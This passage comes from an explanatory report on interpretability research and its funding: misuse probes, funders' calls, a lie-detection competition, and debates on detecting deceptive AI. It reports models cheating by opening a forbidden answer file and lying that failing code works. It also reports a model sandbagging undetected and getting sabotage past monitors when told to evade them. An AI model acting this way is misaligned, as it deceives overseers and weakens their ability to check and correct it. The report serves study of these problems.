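| Preferred probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.42% | 33.87% | 0.2% |

The overall error weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and needless refusals annoy users. In the main results, the language models Flash and Pro both have slightly lower errors than the preferred probe, although one of the paper's figures presents the probes as better than language models. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. When the researchers passed the least certain 8 per cent of cases to Flash, the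 combined error was lower than either detector's alone, although the error bars were wide.

These findings informed Google's decision to use probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, the clearest case so far in which work on a model's internals has changed a product. But the preferred probe still missed more than four in ten of the disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each harmful request as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

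Nobody had to explain what the probes had learned to use them, so they are not a success for interpretability on Marks's narrower definition. They also detect misuse by people, which experts can recognise and label. A model that hides its own aims is harder to detect, because a probe trained on deliberately misaligned models may not work on one that became misaligned by accident.

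## What do funders now ask of interpretability research?

Grant-makers have to choose projects before the work is done, so they publish calls for proposals that describe what they want and what they will probably turn down. Two calls, from 2025 and 2026, cover interpretability in detail. In both, the funders ask researchers to compare their methods with simpler ones, but the 2026 call describes a much narrower range of uses for interpretability methods.

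### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety over five months, according to *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), or substantially more if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. The funder listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. It set a high bar for three others and encouraged applicants to choose a different area.

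Eight of the 21 areas involve studying a model's internals or making models easier to understand.

| Area | Status | What the funder wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Favourite | Realistic tasks on which a model's internals prove useful |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Favourite | Estimates of how often a model will do something too rare to see in tests |
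| Activation monitoring | Unmarked | Probes that catch harmful actions while a model is running |
| Finding feature representations | Unmarked | Ways to find a model's concepts, especially without SAEs |
| Toy models | Unmarked | Small networks that help to explain large ones |
| Externalising reasoning | Unmarked | Models that do more of their reasoning in ordinary language |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Unmarked | Standard tasks for comparing methods |
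| More transparent architectures | High bar | New kinds of model that are easier to understand |

The funder said it was interested in applications because there had been few so far, and because interpretability had rarely outperformed black-box methods. It thought even a partial understanding of a network could reduce risk, and that working towards practical goals was a good way to improve the methods. Google DeepMind's team made a very similar argument that December. But most of the funder's favourite research areas had little to do with interpretability. They included four of the five areas in which one team tries to make a model misbehave and another tries to prevent it.

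A separate guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets conditions for each area. Applicants who proposed to apply white-box techniques had to compare them with the strongest white-box and black-box alternatives. The guide cites Durmus and colleagues, who tried to reduce bias by steering with SAE latents and did no better than with careful prompting. It suggests looking for situations where prompting and fine-tuning fail, such as when a model keeps concealing something even when asked directly. Open Philanthropy expected current techniques to fail at many of the goals it listed and was interested in research that explained why.

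According to the guide, the funder knew of nobody who had yet shown probes to be useful for realistic oversight. The funder again asked for strong baselines. Researchers with plenty of labelled data should compare a probe with a version of the model fine-tuned for the same job, and those with few labels should compare it with a model that has only been given instructions. A probe that lost this comparison could still be worthwhile if adding it to the baseline improved the result.

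That is roughly how Anthropic and Google have since used probes against misuse, so the funder's doubt no longer applies to requests from dangerous users. It still has some force for the funder's greater concern, a model taking harmful actions of its own. The guide recommends probes that detect something about a model's output, such as a false statement the model is about to make, over probes that classify what the model has read.

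### A breakthrough with serious defects

The guide calls SAEs and related methods "a significant breakthrough for identifying representations". It then lists many of the defects that critics later cited, including errors that don't seem to disappear and latents that fail to capture the most basic concepts. Applicants who wanted to find better representations had to say which weakness of SAEs they would address.

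The guide also discourages small changes that only raise scores on established metrics, but does not rule them out. The funder could still support thoughtful modifications of SAEs, but was more likely to choose a method that differed substantially from existing ones.

The guide also suggests a way to catch probes that find concepts a model has never learned to represent. Researchers can train the same probe on a network with randomised weights and compare the two scores. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time on the real model and 85 per cent on the randomised one (invented figures), the model's training accounts for only five percentage points of the probe's accuracy. Researchers could also test whether the probe's direction steers the model as expected.

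Open Philanthropy was still interested in more ambitious work. The guide invites attempts to decompose a model's weights directly, which researchers at Apollo Research and Goodfire later did. The funder also wanted methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people, and accepted that such basic research can take years or decades to produce useful results.

The funder was much less keen on building new, more transparent models. It wrote in its guide that this topic had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and admitted that it might also lack the expertise to recognise the good proposals. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published later that year, are a project of this type. A company can pursue such work without first convincing an outside funder, and the circuits Gao and colleagues found suggest that the funder's high bar for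 these proposals could have kept out some good research.

### Estimating rare failures without a full explanation

The funder's other favoured approach in this field has a similar aim to enumerative safety, but it doesn't require anyone to list a model's concepts. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A developer who tests a million random inputs has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it happen, but it will probably happen eventually once millions of people use the model.

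Wu and Hilton studied ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs. In importance sampling, researchers generate inputs that make the rare output more likely, then correct the estimate to account for this. In activation extrapolation, they model how the activations vary across ordinary inputs and use that to calculate how often the rare output should occur. Neither method requires researchers to interpret any direction in the activations.

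In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling, a black-box method, did better than activation extrapolation, a white-box method. But Open Philanthropy was more excited about activation extrapolation, because it might still work for behaviour so rare, or with such complicated triggers, that importance sampling would never find an example. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to back a white-box method that currently performed worse if there was a specific reason to expect it to do better on harder cases. It also wanted researchers to start with events common enough to count directly, so that they could check the estimates.

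### Did the call respond to Google DeepMind?

The call very probably came before Google DeepMind's negative results in March 2025, but the documents do not prove this because they give only the application deadline, 15 April, and no publication date. If the call had come later, the funder would have had to react to the results, write detailed guidance on 21 areas and leave applicants at most six weeks to respond. The guide's discussion of SAE defects also relies on other researchers' work and does not mention the Google DeepMind post.

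If so, the two documents are separate evidence that doubts were already spreading. But the funder and the laboratory were reading much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached its view independently.

### Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot

Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has also become more specific about interpretability. An earlier programme funded AI safety in general, giving more than two dozen researchers grants of up to $500,000, according to Observer's *Eric Schmidt’s $10 Million Bet on A.I. Safety* (2025). The programme's head, Michael Belinsky, wanted academic research into why some systems are unsafe.

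In 2026, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals, due by 26 May, for a pilot programme on interpretability alone. It offers $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. The programme is meant to test whether interpretability methods can detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer the models away from it. If there are signs of meaningful progress, the pilot may lead to a much larger investment.

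The pilot defines deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. This covers plotting against developers, but it could also cover flattering a user, stating a guess with too much confidence or leaving out something the model knows the user needs. The broad definition gives researchers plenty of examples in today's models, but success with flattery may not carry over to a model that is hiding a plan.

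In its funding call, Schmidt Sciences asks for tools that outperform methods without access to the model's weights, because that would show that understanding the internals had helped. For steering, it is especially interested in methods that beat both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but Schmidt Sciences counts it as a black-box method because it doesn't require anyone to understand them. In AxBench, no method that steers through the activations beat both prompting and fine-tuning.

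The pilot excludes research on SAE training objectives that does not test the effect on monitoring or steering. It also excludes other interpretability projects, including general tools for auditing models, unless they measure progress on deception. Much of the 2024 work on reconstruction scores would therefore not have qualified. Nor would OpenAI's sparse circuits or Goodfire's decomposition of weights, unless the researchers added such a test.

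The pilot funds work on two of the five claims made for SAEs, detection and steering. Work on the other three, complete understanding, discovery and basic science, is eligible only if it helps address deception. This is stricter than Open Philanthropy's call, which still had separate categories for finding representations and for toy models.

The call explicitly invites one kind of negative result, evidence that black-box fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods inspired by interpretability. Researchers who fail to beat the baselines can therefore still produce something the funder wants. The call does not similarly invite results about failed detectors, although a reliable comparison would be just as useful there.

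The pilot's call describes supervised probing as a common interpretability technique and currently the best way to detect deceptive behaviour. That description is open to dispute. On Marks's narrower definition, a probe used only as a classifier isn't interpretability, so a project could meet the funder's standard without anyone learning how the model deceives people. Schmidt Sciences has also paid other people to test the claim that probes are the best detectors.

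### A blinded competition to detect lies

Schmidt Sciences' programme page, *AI Interpretability*, announces a competition in which red teams produce examples of deception and blue teams try to detect it. The blue teams don't see the final test data. Schmidt Sciences wanted this design to force them to show that interpretability tools work in practice, on deceptive behaviour the teams don't know about in advance.

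Cadenza Labs, a research group that works on lie detection, organised a competition with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers study large models remotely. The group's call for people to create the test data, *Red Team*, asks which methods best detect lies and how much researchers gain over black-box tools from access to a model's internals. Each red team would receive $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing, with another $15,000 for delivering a suitable dataset.

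For the competition, a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. The organisers infer its beliefs from the answers it gives consistently when it is under no direct pressure to lie. In one example, a model sees its code fail a series of tests and then tells the user that the code now works.

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the competition's website, describes a contest in which blue teams competed for $50,000 in prizes over about a month in the summer of 2026. Nine teams supplied datasets. The organisers would rank detectors by average AUROC on the hidden datasets, so a detector that worked on only one kind of lie would do badly.

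### How much did access to the internals help?

EleutherAI (2026), a research group that led the competition for most of the month, gives an early answer. In the black-box track, teams could read the conversation, question the suspected model and use a smaller model as a judge. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspected model's activations and next-token probabilities. The table shows AUROC on the two validation datasets, averaged over three model families.

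| Detector | Track | Easier dataset | Harder dataset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge model | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best white-box probe | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI's black-box method | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's white-box method | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

In EleutherAI's black-box method, the judge first answers the question without seeing the suspected model's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a plain list of claims. Finally, it decides twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options reversed the second time, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

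The white-box method also asks the suspected model whether the reply was accurate and honest, and measures how much more likely the model is to answer "no" than "yes". It adds a linear probe only when the conversation involves tools and the judge finds no factual claim to check.

Access to the internals raised the average from 0.926 to 0.945, which removes about a quarter of the remaining ranking errors. Some of that gain came from the model's output probabilities, so the activations contributed less than the full difference. On one of the three model families, the white-box method did slightly worse than the black-box one on the harder dataset. Another team, SAIN Groningen, overtook EleutherAI on the last day with about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track, a similar gap.

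All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, tending to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. This makes it hard to accept the pilot's claim that probes are the best detectors in general, though they may still be the best on data close to their training data.

These are validation scores reported by a competitor, and they are probably somewhat too high because teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes and adjust it to the results. When EleutherAI published its account, the organisers had not yet released the scores on the hidden data that make the competition blinded.

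The competition's results may also understate the value of white-box methods in the cases that matter most. The judge succeeded largely by checking facts, using its own knowledge as a stand-in for what the suspected model knew. EleutherAI doubts this will work when the suspected model knows much more than the judge, or when a long report misleads by omission without containing a clear falsehood. Schmidt Sciences expects access to internals to be especially valuable where people can't easily check an answer. Testing that well would require lies that a weaker judge can't expose by checking facts.

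### Where basic science still fits

In parallel with the pilot, Schmidt Sciences ran another call, for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, and this one is considerably more open to basic research. It offers up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones. Schmidt Sciences is most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger grants.

In the research agenda it published for this programme, Schmidt Sciences asks how a model comes to represent beliefs and goals internally during training, and whether researchers can detect a model that has learned "pass the evaluation" instead of "be safe". Answering these questions about mechanisms does not require building a lie detector. The agenda leaves open when changing a model's features or circuits is better than ordinary training on its behaviour, whereas the aim of the pilot is to find methods that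 can outperform such training.

The programme still requires more than curiosity. Its list of common reasons for rejection includes vague promises to "explore" something, missing baselines, and tools or benchmarks without a convincing argument that they measure what they are meant to. Applicants must also explain what people will learn if the project fails. A two-week time limit like Google DeepMind's would make little sense for grants that run for up to three years, so the funder has to ask more of these questions at the start.

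### Has the money followed the wording?

None of these documents shows how much money interpretability receives. Open Philanthropy's $40 million covered all 21 areas. Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants to its pilot in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have announced any awards yet. The size of individual grants is little help in estimating the total unless we also know how many there are.

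Awards from the wider programmes are hard to sort by subfield. George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving awarded $820,000 to Shi Feng's laboratory and $680,000 to his collaborator Kiante Brantley at Harvard. Schmidt Sciences also supported the work through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. Feng will study how models learn to mislead their supervisors, and develop benchmarks and ways for people to detect the deception. The interpretability pilot also concerns deception, but nothing the university describes in Feng's project requires reading activations.

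The same programme also awarded Aylin Caliskan $300,000 for research on motivated reasoning in language models, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Researchers could study motivated reasoning from a model's answers, its internals or both, so counting every grant on deception or reasoning as interpretability would exaggerate the field's funding.

Government funding totals also don't show how much money goes to interpretability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The total has since reached £27 million for alignment research as a whole, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the project has announced its first 60 grantees. Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic are among the other backers, so adding this total to their own spending could count some money twice.

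A funder can issue a more sceptical call while spending more. If it spent $4 million on interpretability one year and $8 million the next, but added a rule against SAE research without a practical test, the second call would look less enthusiastic although the budget had doubled. The two calls here also come from different organisations, so the contrast between them may reflect different preferences rather than a change of mind over time.

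The wording can still affect research even if the total doesn't change. A university group that wants money from the pilot has good reason to plan a comparison with prompting from the start, and to study deception rather than another topic. But applicants can also use the funder's terms to describe work they already wanted to do. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the experiments that funded groups ran before and after the calls.

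### Commercial reasons and safety reasons

Investors in an interpretability company have a further reason to pay for the work, since customers may want models they can correct. Goodfire's recent research shows how closely this commercial interest can overlap with safety. Booth's TIME story, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes a technique that the company announced in November 2026. Goodfire uses signals from inside a model during training to reward it for reaching an answer in the right way as well as for getting it right.

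In one experiment, models had to solve maths puzzles and had access to a file of answers that they were told not to open. Because ordinary training rewarded correct answers, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says that adding a penalty based on a probe sharply reduces this kind of cheating. In early tests, the technique could also make models less likely to flatter users, and make models that read medical images less likely to rely on misleading clues.

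A hospital might pay for the last of these without any interest in the risks of advanced AI. Investment in Goodfire could therefore grow because its tools improve ordinary products, even if they didn't help detect a model that was deceiving its developers. A method for catching rare deception, meanwhile, might be very valuable for safety but have few paying customers.

Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. Thomas Fel, one of the paper's authors, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read. The hospital could check its image model on new scans from patients whose diagnosis is already known. It is much harder to check whether a language model has stopped cheating or has learned to cheat without setting off the probe.

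## On which views of AI risk does each version of the case hold?

A probe that misses some cheating may be valuable or nearly useless, depending on what advanced AI is like and how much protection people need from any one tool. Pragmatic and ambitious researchers agree fairly well about what today's methods can do but disagree more about the future, so a reader can accept all the evidence so far and favour either approach.

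### How much time is left?

Google DeepMind's team wants its research to be useful within about ten years. In December 2025 it was unsure when AGI would arrive, but thought two to five years was likely enough that it especially valued work that would help by then. It thought researchers could make the most difference with such work, partly because today's models are better stand-ins for systems built soon than for those built decades from now.

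A short deadline hurts ambitious research more than it hurts work such as probes. A probe is useful as soon as it works, but Gao's plan is to explain small models completely, then develop a general theory, and then develop methods for the most capable models. If dangerous systems arrive before this work is finished, the partial theory may not protect anyone. Amodei's timetable has the same problem, since extremely capable AI could arrive years before his "MRI for AI".

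More time makes ambitious research feasible but doesn't make it the better choice. The team would still want frequent practical tests if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research with feedback makes faster progress for the same effort. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years has good reason to prefer Gao's approach if they trust his measures of progress, but if they distrust those measures, they might expect 20 years of work on the wrong thing.

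A commenter on the team's essay argued instead that if timelines are too short for the necessary research, people should try to gain more time, and alignment researchers should consider moving into policy and activism. A slowdown would probably help ambitious research most, though campaigning for one would take researchers away from that work.

### Will dangerous systems resemble today's models?

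The team expects that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will look roughly like current language models, while Gao expects the first AGI to look very different. The team admits that anyone who agrees with Gao should be less enthusiastic about its approach, but adds that they should also be less enthusiastic about nearly all safety research based on experiments.

This includes much ambitious research, because a complete account of one transformer might be useless for a system with another design. General knowledge is more likely to carry over. The team cites superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across architectures, but it also thinks that much of the field's work transfers badly and that it is hard to predict which parts will carry over.

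Long timelines give ambitious research more time to succeed, but they also give developers more time to change how models work. The case for this research is strongest if dangerous systems are far off and findings about today's networks still apply to those systems.

Future systems could also keep today's design but behave differently. Prefill attacks work well now, but one commenter expected them to work less well as models become more capable and start looking out for them. The commenter suggested testing methods on models that researchers have taught about such attacks. Nanda agreed this is a good way to test a specific prediction, but he prefers a real model that already has the problem, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its evaluation awareness.

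Models may also keep learning after release. In the discussion of Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), a commenter feared that explanations of such a model would soon go out of date. Nanda thought this would happen only if the later learning used a sizeable fraction of the original training compute, in which case developers could afford to retrain tools such as SAEs. Redoing a complete account of the model's mechanisms would be much harder, so continual learning is a bigger problem for the ambitious approach.

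### Can interpretability reliably detect deception?

Nanda's essay responds to a common argument for interpretability that he used to accept. The argument is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal computation seems much harder, so the reliable way to check it is to look inside. He was responding to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, and at first presented the essay as a refutation of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path. He changed that framing after noticing that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim.

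Nanda accepts that behaviour is weak evidence about a deceptive model, but thinks that looking inside the model has equally fundamental problems. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy special cases. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Above all, it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, because researchers who find nothing can't tell whether they have understood enough of it.

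Nanda therefore doubts that any current research, white-box or black-box, will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggests a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". A commenter mentioned a linear probe from Apollo Research that seemed to detect strategic deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models.

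Another commenter proposed a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Nanda thought this might work with a strict enough definition of understanding, but worried that many mechanisms that each make sense could do something unexpected together. He mainly doubted whether anyone could understand that much of a model. Another participant said existing explanations account for at most about 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they cover.

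Another suggestion was that researchers need to know only whether deception by models is common and rising or rare and falling. Partial methods could be enough for this, but a measured fall in deception might also mean that models had become better at hiding it.

Some uses of AI require near certainty. Amodei notes that people avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because a few mistakes could be very harmful and nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. If safety in general requires near certainty, pragmatic interpretability is inadequate by its supporters' own account. Ambitious research aims for enough certainty but is far from achieving it. Nanda sees three remaining options: to avoid creating superintelligence, to have less capable AI systems find better methods, or to deploy superintelligence without fully reliable safeguards and "roll the dice".

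### One safeguard among several

Nanda still wants to invest in interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways. Probes, which take little compute, can be one of these safeguards. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Interpretability can also improve black-box tests, for example by changing a model's internal representation of whether it is being tested. When a model does something strange, interpretability can suggest explanations for researchers to check by other means.

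A safeguard can be useful even if it is worse than the one already in place. Suppose a text monitor misses 20 per cent of deceptive actions and a probe misses 40 per cent (invented figures). If their mistakes are independent, only 8 per cent of the actions get past both. If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, it adds nothing, and 20 per cent still get through.

The value of such odds also depends on how an AI could cause a disaster. An AI that had to get past five independent checks, each of which catches half of all attempts, would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if it could do the damage in a single action that faced one such check. Partial detection is therefore worth much more to people who expect a long series of suspicious acts than to those who expect one decisive act with no warning.

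Introducing his interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people "muddle through" if they also use other techniques. Taken literally, these figures mean noticing a concept about 81 per cent of the times the model uses it. A monitor that did this would be very useful, but its detection rate would be far below 99.9 per cent.

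### Is partial risk reduction worth having?

Richard Ngo, who had argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs, also complained in his comments on the team's essay that much of the safety field was no longer trying to solve the problem. He meant work such as evaluations, forecasting and frightening demonstrations. He wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up", and considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than such work but a step in the same direction.

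Rohin Shah replied that many people do believe partial measures can substantially reduce risk, and that the vast majority of progress happens this way. His examples included monitoring models' written reasoning and AI control, which tries to keep models from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He thought these could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody would know in advance that they were enough. Nanda agreed that partial measures can greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment. Looking for a much bigger breakthrough might achieve more or waste a lot of time.

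Ngo then clarified his complaint, saying he wants more science, meaning research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. Ambitious interpretability was trying to do this. Pragmatic interpretability aims to make models safer by engineering, and he feared that in practice it would mostly produce evidence for persuading politicians and company leaders. For example, a method that stops models from acting differently in tests could be used to make models safer or to produce such evidence.

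Ngo accepted that engineering might reduce risk, but thought this would take luck and that the work could easily do harm instead. Shah granted that any particular effort could backfire, but expected the overall effect to be clearly positive. They therefore disagree mainly about whether people can tell which partial measures help.

Shah also found it odd that Ngo held this view while putting the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent. In complex situations, Shah expects the chance of success to follow an S-shaped curve, where small improvements matter most in the middle. For example, if a measure raises the odds of a good outcome by 22 per cent (an invented figure), a 50 per cent chance rises to 55 per cent, but a 2 per cent chance rises only to about 2.4 per cent. Shah admitted exceptions, such as a world in which people can barely tell which measures are improvements, which is close to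 what Ngo seems to believe.

Shah's position is more convincing for measures that people can test directly, such as a probe that blocks requests for help with weapons. Ngo's doubts matter more for a tool whose main effect is to make a company more confident about releasing a model, because misplaced confidence could increase the risk. Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability one of the few kinds of safety work that seem robustly good, but deeper understanding isn't obviously safe either. A commenter on Nanda's essay worried that it could help developers, or AI systems themselves, make models more capable sooner.

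### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Black-box methods did well partly because current models reason in text that people can read. In the Gemini shutdown investigation, this text suggested the explanation before the team examined any activations. Nanda told Wiblin that this was very convenient but "also very fragile".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reasoning that was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on the measure of control over its reasoning, compared with 16.1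 per cent for Sol. The Stack quotes Astra's system card as describing the decline in monitorability as "substantial".

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model hides one line of reasoning inside apparently unrelated text, and thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the point in Nanda's essay that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps.

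A change in model architecture could weaken that limit. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before producing the next token. Running the layers four times (a number chosen for illustration) would raise Google DeepMind's estimate for a 50-layer model from about 100 sequential steps per token to about 400.

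Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki and several colleagues had co-authored a 2025 paper that called monitoring written reasoning valuable but fragile.

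OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning, which is a good argument for studying activations. But a greater need for white-box methods doesn't make them work better. Researchers often check these methods against what a model writes, so without readable reasoning they will find it harder to decide which examples are deceptive when they train a probe.

Some black-box methods would still work if nobody could read the model's reasoning. One commenter on Nanda's essay, who works on AI control, said his group's research had basically always assumed that nobody could monitor it. Another commenter thought that reasoning in vectors would probably still be somewhat interpretable, since lessons from ordinary language models might apply.

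Google DeepMind's team considers it extremely important to detect deception in less readable reasoning, but thinks that too little is known about future models that reason this way to study the problem productively now. Choosing research by its proxy tasks has a weakness here, because the best time to start may be before a good task exists. Less readable reasoning therefore strengthens the case for white-box research in general, but it favours complete reverse engineering only if simpler tools such as probes also fail.

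### Could AI researchers revive the ambitious programme?

Complete understanding seems out of reach partly because there is so much to explain, but AI systems that do research could supply far more labour than the field has now. In his essay, Nanda says he can't predict what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" would achieve, and he thinks it reasonably likely that such labour will be available before superintelligence. These systems could inspect every latent in an SAE, for instance, although he would give priority to using them to oversee other AI.

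The evidence from 2026 is encouraging for audits, since AI agents did well at finding the planted fault in the experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. It is less encouraging for complete understanding, since the language model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used could write reliable rules for only a small share of a sparse model's weights. A better AI might write better rules, but it can't find a short rule where none exists. In both studies, people also chose the question and designed the method, which would be the hardest parts to automate.

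More labour also does little to solve the measurement problem. AI systems doing the research could produce millions of explanations that score well on a faulty test, much as Drori's pruning found neat circuits that the model wasn't using. People would also have to trust these systems to do research meant to find out whether such systems deserve trust. Nanda likewise requires that the systems be sufficiently aligned or controlled. Probes and other pragmatic tools could help meet that condition, so an ambitious programme run by AI may depend on earlier pragmatic work.

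If AI systems will do most of the explaining, people who favour the ambitious programme have less reason to explain more circuits by hand today. They have more reason to develop the strict tests that Gao wants, because automated researchers will need them.

### An example with invented numbers

Wiblin summarizes Nanda's view of interpretability as having moved from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Which is better depends on how likely and how large the benefits are. All the numbers below are invented.

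Suppose pragmatic work has a 60 per cent chance (*q*) of reducing the risk from AI by 1 unit (*v*), and success in ambitious work would reduce it by 10 units (*V*). Let *p* be the chance that ambitious work would succeed within 20 years, and *f* the share of those successes that would come before dangerous systems arrive. The two kinds of work have equal expected value when

$$p\,f\,V = q\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q\,v}{f\,V} = \frac{0.06}{f}$$

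If success is equally likely to come in any of the 20 years, a deadline of *T* years gives *f = T*/20. Pragmatic work is assumed to pay off before the shortest deadline in the table.

| Years until dangerous systems | Share of successes in time (*f*) | Break-even chance of success (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 6% |
| 10 | 50% | 12% |
| 5 | 25% | 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 60% |

Someone who gives the ambitious programme a 15 per cent chance of success should therefore prefer it if the deadline is ten years away, but not if it is five. With less than about 14 months left, even someone certain that the programme would succeed within 20 years should not prefer it. A short deadline could count against the programme even more than this, because a theory of how networks work is unlikely to be finished in the programme's first few years.

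Automated research would have the opposite effect. If the deadline is five years away but AI systems do ten years' worth of ambitious research in the final year, the programme gets 14 years of work in total. The break-even chance then falls from 24 per cent to about 9 per cent, provided that AI doesn't also make pragmatic work more effective.

The example is just as sensitive to the value of partial risk reduction. Ngo might put the expected benefit of pragmatic work close to zero, and so might someone who thinks detection is useful only when it is nearly certain. If *v* is 0.1 instead of 1, the break-even chance with a five-year deadline falls from 24 to 2.4 per cent, so even an approach with a small chance of success is worth pursuing.

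The table shows how each assumption affects the two cases if the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Pragmatic work | Ambitious work |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems arrive within about five years | Stronger, since results can come in time | Much weaker, unless AI speeds up the research |
| They are 20 years away | Still useful, but less urgent | Stronger, if its measures of progress are reliable |
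| They resemble today's language models | Stronger, since today's tasks are good proxies | Stronger, since explanations carry over |
| They work very differently | Weaker | Weaker, except for general principles |
| Better odds of catching deception are enough | Strong | Not necessary, though it could help |
| Only near-certain detection is enough | Fails | Aims high enough, but is far from succeeding |
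| Partial measures usually reduce risk | Strong | Has to beat a useful alternative |
| Nobody can tell which partial measures help | Weak | Stronger, if understanding itself is safe |
| Models keep reasoning in readable text | Black-box methods are often enough | Less urgent |
| Reasoning becomes unreadable | Shifts towards probes and other white-box tools | Stronger if those simpler tools fail |
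| AI can do trustworthy interpretability research | Helps to establish that trust | Much stronger |
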